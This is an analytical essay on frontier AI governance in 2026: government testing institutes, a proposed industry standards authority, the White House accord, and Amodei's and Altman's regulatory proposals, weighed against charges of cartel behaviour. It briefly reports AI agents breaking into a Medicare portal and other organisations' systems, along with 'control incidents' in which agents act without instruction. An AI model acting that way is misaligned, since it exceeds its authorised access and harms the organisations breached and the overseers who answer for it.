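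Hiring from companies gives a government knowledge it would otherwise have to ask them for. But former employees may bring their old employers' assumptions or hope to go back. In September 2026 Byrne asked ministers whether they would review the rules on moves between senior policy posts and major technology companies. He was writing about Matt Clifford's resignation as chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds research, so the case is weak evidence about AISI's own staff.

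The evidence on methods favours the institutes' defenders. AISI built Inspect, the software framework it uses to run tests, and released it for anyone to use. It also developed its own tests of whether models can copy themselves, break out of a restricted environment or carry out a long cyberattack. It does collaborate with companies, for example with Microsoft on evaluating high-risk abilities. But OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly objected that the British and American institutes use different tests, which suggests the companies did not write them.

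The companies now also get some expertise from the institutes. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and the companies had no reason to exaggerate an outsider's contribution. Neither company lists any that CAISI found, though CAISI may have reported some privately.

British government guidance drew partly on the companies' own practices. In October 2023, before it opened its AI institute, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a set of suggested practices. One was to adopt a safety framework, as Anthropic had done the month before. *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a press release from the British technology department (DSIT), acknowledged that some of the practices came from companies and said others were under discussion among academics and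 campaigners.

Three years later, American officials had more material of their own to draw on. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The frameworks that ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists as sources for the guidance are all government publications, and CAISI also drew on its experience of running tests.

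Companies could influence NIST's work through its consortium, which began in 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. A consortium group that works on monitoring and containing agents commented on the October practices. Neither its comments nor their effect on the text is public, so the list of sources may understate the companies' influence. Two documents from two countries are also a small sample. Finding out how much of the guidance relies on company or Frontier Model Forum papers would require counting citations across all of it.

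Governments still rely heavily on companies to learn what happens inside them. Kasten pointed out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew about it. AISI tests the systems some developers use to monitor their own agents, but only with those developers' cooperation. No test of a finished model would have revealed the Medicare breach. Hiring people who know how to test for dangerous abilities does not give an institute access to a company's private records.

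### Which risks count

The two institutes concentrate on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI systems, much like the Forum. In February 2025 the British government replaced the word "Safety" in AISI's name with "Security" and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government announced an agreement with Anthropic the same day, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Critics can add that Google and Microsoft asked EU governments to make testing for discrimination optional.

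The change suited the companies, but a government worried about crime and national security would choose many of the same subjects. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, defended AISI's attention to harm caused by models themselves by citing the International AI Safety Report. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, was one of the independent experts behind the EU Code of Practice. Companies, ministers and many independent scientists probably agree on the worst dangers, so the overlap alone does not show that ministers took their priorities from the companies.

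Cases where the industry's priorities differed from the government's are more informative. OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025, and that December AISI published a large study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people. AISI has also studied how chatbots inform voters and whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. It would have had little reason to do this work if it had simply adopted OpenAI's priorities.

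The October guidance on incidents is another example. The Forum's March advice to CAISI had treated prompt injection by outside attackers as a main cause of harmful actions by agents. The new guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent acts without instruction from anyone, and excludes prompt injection, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. It also covers near misses, recommends independent auditors, and advises developers to notify the government. The Forum had left out most of these subjects. The summer's incidents probably explain the change better than any independent thinking at CAISI, but CAISI would have been slower to make it if it had seen only what the industry showed it.

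On 12 October AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices it thinks developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry and others to develop them. AISI has no regulatory powers, so it cannot require developers to adopt any of them.

Critics say that a government tester that needs the companies' permission to test is now proposing to write good practice with them, and that the result will probably be close to what the companies already do. Defenders reply that companies know which precautions are workable, and that AISI had published unwelcome findings about GPT-6 Astra only two weeks before the proposal. AISI also chose which practices to call urgent, whereas the 2023 British guidance took many of its ideas from companies.

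The finished practices will be better evidence than the invitation to cooperate. One useful practice would be outside testing before a company starts using a new model widely among its own staff. OpenAI has at least once finished outside testing only after such use, so this rule would slow it down.

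## The charge of a cartel and the plan for a self-regulatory authority

Critics have accused AI companies of using safety to protect themselves from competition since around the time the Frontier Model Forum was founded. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. In his version, the bootleggers were chief executives who wanted a government-approved cartel, protected from start-ups and free models. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of trying to capture the regulation of their own industry. Both critics had commercial interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Meta was giving its models away when LeCun made his accusation, though it joined the Forum seven months later.

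Andreessen and LeCun were mostly objecting to speeches and testimony. By the autumn of 2026, critics had a specific plan to object to.

### How a federal body became a private one

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei complained that AI was advancing much faster than legislators could act. President Trump had just set up his voluntary scheme for testing frontier models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted the scheme to require testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

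Compulsory testing can still be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could proceed if it missed its deadline, which might happen often with a staff of about 30. The institute also questioned the framework's reliance on private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers and the government could examine them itself, perhaps faster.

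In July, Hassabis proposed a different arrangement, in which the United States would create an organisation to test the most powerful systems before their public release. It could be a partnership between government and industry, or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, the stockbrokers' body. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes him as saying that most of the money would probably have to come from industry, because the body would need world-class technical staff and a lot of computing power. CAISI's lack of both supports his argument. FINRA is also funded by its members, but it answers to a government agency.

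OpenAI, Anthropic and Google held several working-group meetings from July onwards, according to etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). Altman said that he would welcome a federal framework but that the leading developers had to set up a standards body even without US government support. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

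The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order, but too few officials backed it and the plan stalled, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). On 24 September, The Information reported that the companies were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

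The proposed body was tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and certify outside auditors. Incident reporting and auditing are two of the biggest gaps in the Forum's work, so the authority would in principle be an improvement. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

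Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bengali summary of The Information's report, adds that the companies had approached two former White House officials about becoming chief executive, Sriram Krishnan, who advised on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The companies had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or only write the standards. That choice matters because an authority without its own testers would have to rely on auditors to discover that a member's model was dangerous, and the member would probably choose and pay them.

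As of early December 2026 there was no good evidence that the authority existed. Online claims that it had launched in early October do not fit what its founders said later. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers still needed to work together to establish common standards. They also complained that OpenAI was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers were making comparable ones. An authority that had been running for two months should have been able to tell them. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, lists what had followed the companies' September promises and does not mention the authority either.

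The article does mention the White House accord.

### An accord of 308 words

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company to do four things:

- monitor what its models can do during training and after release
- give an internal team the power to verify this
- submit to an independent outside auditor
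- have a committee of the board oversee the process

AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary hostile to the companies, notes that the 308-word accord uses "should" throughout, names no auditors, and sets no deadlines or consequences. The signatories already ran safety teams, commissioned outside evaluations and had some board oversight. AI Central argues that the accord is valuable to them because of a line suggesting that the measures may later make sense as law. If Congress followed that suggestion, the signatories would have written the rules and complied with them before they took effect, while smaller developers would have to set up the same teams, evaluations and oversight from scratch.

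The accord fell short of what the companies had been demanding in public that month. AI Central treats this as part of one strategy, but a simpler explanation is that the companies may have signed the most the administration would offer, since the White House had already failed to agree on its own draft order. Signing therefore doesn't show whether a company wanted strict rules or none.

Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with almost the same access as its employees. That comparison is generous, because an auditor who visits once a year and reads what the company hands over would satisfy the accord as AI Central describes it.

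Supporters of light regulation liked the voluntary approach. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) described the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" released by the White House and leading companies as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. He thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

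### Would it be a cartel?

On 13 September, the day after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of development, Aidan Gomez of Cohere wrote that the dominant American developers were forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to CNA, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected over who writes them, who gets to take part and whose interests they protect. The reported plan for the authority supports his objection, because the three companies designed it among themselves and it reportedly gives smaller developers no part. Two months later Cohere signed the "Paris call", whose signatories also promised to shut their systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit. Gomez will evidently accept some safety commitments when governments are involved and the big American companies are not running the process.

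In the legal sense, a cartel is a group of competitors that agrees to limit output or raise prices, and American antitrust law treats such agreements harshly. A good motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

If three companies agree to train their next models more slowly, they have agreed to limit output. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. A critic can read that as an admission that the companies would lose nothing. But the same is true in the racing model, where two companies that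 are both careful earn 6 each instead of 3. A cartel and a truce in a dangerous race can both raise profits, but they affect everyone else differently. Customers of a cartel pay more and get nothing for it, while a truce would leave the public with better-tested models and fewer accidents.

If the companies agreed not to release any model until it had passed certain tests, a company that finished the tests early could release early, and outsiders could see how the agreement served safety. An agreement not to release anything before March would be much harder to defend, because it would delay well-tested and untested models alike.

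Losing federal oversight made this problem worse, because FINRA's legal power over competing firms depends on it. A private authority would face fairly low legal risk in writing technical standards or certifying auditors, but high risk if it told members when they could train or release a model, which Amodei thinks is the most urgent part. So even if the authority opens on schedule, it could not legally do much about the pace of development without permission from Congress.

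The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, is unlikely to welcome an exemption for the companies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described their safety campaign as a way to lock out rivals through compliance costs, according to AI Central. The commission is also investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and others disclosed and contained the year's incidents. It plans to compel testimony from the companies and from METR, which examined several of the incidents.

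### Rules that only giants can afford

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals regulatory capture. In an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, Sacks argues that testing and audits are fixed costs, which big developers can absorb, especially if they sell a single family of models. He says the system would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build for their own use.

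This is the entry-barrier argument from the economic models, and it is sound for audits and paperwork. It is weaker against Amodei's proposal, because he wants the law to apply only to frontier companies. Lawfare notes that in his earlier writing he also repeatedly asks legislators to reduce the burden on smaller, non-frontier companies. A hospital that adapts a small model to read its own records would not be covered. Sacks could reply that regulators tend to widen their scope, or that a threshold would discourage firms like Cohere from trying to reach the frontier. Those are reasonable worries, but he was describing a different law from the one Amodei proposed.

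The exemption also has critics. According to the same article, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, particularly ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards. Amodei cannot satisfy both Sacks and those advocates. He chose the version that is easier on small companies, which is some evidence against the idea that he wants to burden them.

Sacks's argument also does not cover delays, the most expensive thing Amodei has asked for. An audit might cost every company about the same, but a delay costs larger companies more. A six-week delay costs about $1.4 billion for a model that would bring in $1 billion a month, and about $7 million for a start-up's model that would bring in $5 million a month. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would push for more audits and shorter delays.

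According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a video start-up, said Amodei had written pages on how to align AI and nothing on how to align the officials who would control it. He also thought that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut others out. Freedom Bunker is a partisan site and a weak source, but the worry about officials has some basis. The White House ordered CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models in June, and an agency that could block a competitor's model would be much more tempting to interfere with than one that only writes reports.

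Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same fear. He does not trust a regulator controlled by the White House, so he wants an independent body to set standards and conduct audits, building on companies' existing safety systems. That would protect the body from White House interference, but unless someone other than the companies chose its board, it would still be exposed to the kind of interference that Gomez complains about.

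### The critics who want more law

Other critics think the companies are asking for too little. Senator Bernie Sanders said in September that the world needed binding international safety rules instead of the industry's voluntary standards. Bill Gates also said self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that when Amodei outlined a law on 30 November, Casar replied that merely slowing development would not be enough.

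The harshest attack came from people who share Anthropic's stated worries. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement accusing Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence while weakening its safety commitments, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* describes the statement but does not say which regulation is meant. Without that detail, readers cannot check whether the regulation served Anthropic at the public's expense, as Carpenter and Moss would ask.

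The Center for AI Safety makes a more serious claim, if true, that Anthropic's leadership is roughly the sole funder of AI safety organisations, which therefore hesitate to criticise the company. "Sole funder" is probably an exaggeration, because other philanthropists have supported the field for years. But Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and the company raised more than $81 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market flotation ever. If safety organisations depended on that money, politicians could not treat their support for regulation as independent, the way they could treat the Baptists' support in Yandle's account.

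Critics from these two camps make conflicting accusations, though both say the companies are serving themselves. Sacks thinks the companies want heavy rules to keep competitors out, while Sanders thinks they want light ones to protect their freedom. Evidence that Amodei sincerely wants a strict law supports Sacks's accusation and weakens Sanders's, so a critic who makes both accusations has to explain which companies want which rules.

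In September, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the warnings irresponsible and suggested that they were part of a coordinated campaign, but he signed the accord two weeks later. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on and loses money if its customers slow down, so his stake in the matter is at least as large as theirs.

### What Amodei and Altman asked for

The companies have replied to the charge of self-interest differently. Altman said in September that people get very scared when they think someone in the industry might not do the right thing, and that companies should coordinate to have time to work safely. He also said the world should trust American AI companies to act responsibly, according to etnet. Amodei replied that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier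 Essay*.

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, both men published proposals within hours of each other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report, describes them in detail:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a frontier model's safety whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as when they released it, and would report serious incidents.
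- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outsiders access similar to an employee's, as some bank supervisors have.
- **A speed limit.** A much more capable new model could not help to develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
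- **Capability thresholds.** Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models past certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match.

The speed limit is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build the next generation of AI systems with less and less human involvement. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a model before it started changing later models.

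Amodei is right to address internal use, since nobody was about to release the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. His proposal is stricter on this point than the Forum's admission criteria, which deal mainly with releases.

He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes shielding compliant companies from lawsuits. Both positions are unusual for an industry that had spent the previous year asking for federal preemption. They make it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to replace strong state rules with weak federal ones.

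OpenAI's proposal rests on agreement between developers. Altman and Brockman want limits on how intelligent AI systems can become relative to people, and these limits would loosen as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before they passed each threshold. The essay gives governments no specific role. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to companies that broke it. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a great deal, and said it was not a natural position for him to be excited about, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

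OpenAI suggests measuring the thresholds with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the right piece a one in eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted that the figure is hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models cut text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a page, but the first cuts it into 1,000 pieces and the second into 1,500. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has one of 4 and looks far more capable.

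The measure also misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its own code. These flaws do not make the proposal dishonest. OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity over time, even though rivals could learn from it. Amodei welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure. But a limit that each company measures for itself would have the same weakness as the thresholds in the safety frameworks.

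### Putting the motives to the test

If the companies' safety bodies were a front for avoiding law, the companies would oppose binding rules. A company that wanted to keep out competitors would support rules that burdened its rivals more than itself. A company that wanted to raise the safety floor would accept burdens on itself, as long as its rivals had to bear them too. The table compares these expectations with what the companies have done.

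| What the company did | Avoiding law | Burdening rivals | Raising the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the White House accord | Fits | Fits, if Congress later copies it | Fits, as a first step |
| Proposed standards agreed between developers (OpenAI) | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Asked for powers to block training and releases (Anthropic) | Does not fit | Fits, if the leaders can easily pass the tests | Fits |
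| Opposed protection from lawsuits (Anthropic) | Does not fit | Fits poorly | Fits |
| Backed tighter controls on chip exports (Anthropic) | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Delayed its own training before any law required it (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |

Raising minimum safety standards is the only motive that fits every row, but it is also the easiest to claim, and several rows barely help to distinguish it from the others. The export controls are the clearest example. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Amodei supports three bills that would tighten restrictions on technology such as Nvidia's chips, and that legislators were negotiating in November to include them in the annual defence bill. The bills would hurt Nvidia and Chinese developers, leaving Anthropic with weaker competition. They might also keep dangerous capabilities away from governments that would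 misuse them. A company would therefore support the bills whether it wanted to improve safety or weaken its competitors.

The delays are more informative, because a company that delays loses ground to its competitors. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, a six-week delay gives up half of it. Diario TI reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and security work, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

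Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay, but outsiders cannot check this. The company may have needed to fix 18,000 security problems before it could safely train anything, in which case the delay was ordinary engineering work that it explained publicly. Amodei describes the measures as experiments, and Anthropic can end them at any time. Its share price rose by more than 10% on the day he announced the delay, which suggests investors were not alarmed, but this is weak evidence because the shares were recovering from a fall the week before.

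OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause came after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so the company would have stopped whether it was alarmed or embarrassed. A company can't hurt a competitor by delaying its own work, so moat-building doesn't explain these delays. They fit an attempt to forestall regulation well, because a company that wanted to persuade legislators that no law was needed would want to make a visible, voluntary sacrifice of a few weeks.

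Amodei has also asked for legislation, which does not fit an attempt to forestall it. He called for compulsory testing in June, for government help with pacing in September and for powers to block models in November. By then, The Business Times reports, sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. If Amodei had been bluffing, he should have become vaguer as the chance of a law increased, but he became more specific.

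A less flattering explanation is that a company that expects a law whatever it does will want to draft it itself. This could also explain the accord, the authority and much of the industry's technical advice. To tell whether the companies are sincere, we would have to look at the details of the draft, one of which is especially important.

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in January that is better than any other, and OpenAI finishes an equally good one in March. One version of the 60-day wait would cover only models well ahead of the field. Anthropic could not use its model for research until March, while OpenAI would not have to wait, so Anthropic would lose its lead. Another version would cover every model above a fixed level of ability. Both companies would wait 60 days, and Anthropic would keep its two-month lead. The phrase "much more capable" could become either version, and Amodei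 has proposed no figures for his thresholds. Anthropic's support for the first version, which hurts the leader, would be strong evidence of good faith.

In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) raised a broader form of this problem. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, and is willing to accept that the concern is sincere. But he points out that Anthropic was then winning the race, had been profitable for two quarters and was preparing to sell shares by telling investors about a $30 trillion market. The Center for AI Safety adds that Anthropic told investors its accelerating development was strengthening its lead. A company in front has less to lose from a rule that slows everybody. Karpf concludes that someone other than Amodei should set the pace, and that conclusion holds even if Amodei is completely honest.

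On its own, Anthropic bars a new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop its successors for 14 days, but it asks Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A careful firm in the racing model would do the same, because waiting puts it at much less of a disadvantage when competitors have to wait too, though critics could also call the difference hypocrisy.

The companies' public warnings about AI have also exposed them to legal risk. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to stop what the groups call an unlawful path to disaster. The Center for AI Safety reports that the lawsuit quotes leading figures from all five companies on how dangerous AI could be. Even if the warnings were only marketing, the plaintiffs can now use them to argue that the companies knew the risks.

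Embedded evaluators are the best available check on the companies' claims, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them. thezvi, who praised the promise, writes that the companies have not fully kept it, because they have intellectual property to protect and are not giving the evaluators the full access of an employee. He also thinks a determined company could game compulsory risk reports without much difficulty, since Anthropic already keeps separate documents for the law and for its own policy. If evaluators could see the records behind the six-week delay, they could say whether the company waited for safety reasons or would have waited anyway.

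Google has given the least evidence of giving anything up. Hassabis supported Amodei's call for a slower pace in September, and on 30 November he endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact under which humans would always control AI. Between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series. Google may have tested all of them thoroughly, and supporting a collective slowdown does not oblige a company to slow down alone. But while Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting delays, Google, their partner in the planned authority, was acting like the fast company in the racing model.

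No vote has yet forced any of these companies to choose between its proposal and its interests. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and eleven weeks after his September essay Congress had passed nothing. A company risks little by asking for a strict law that seems unlikely to pass. Once a bill contains a 60-day wait and a start date for it, the companies' lobbyists will have to take a position, and their filings will show how much they spend.
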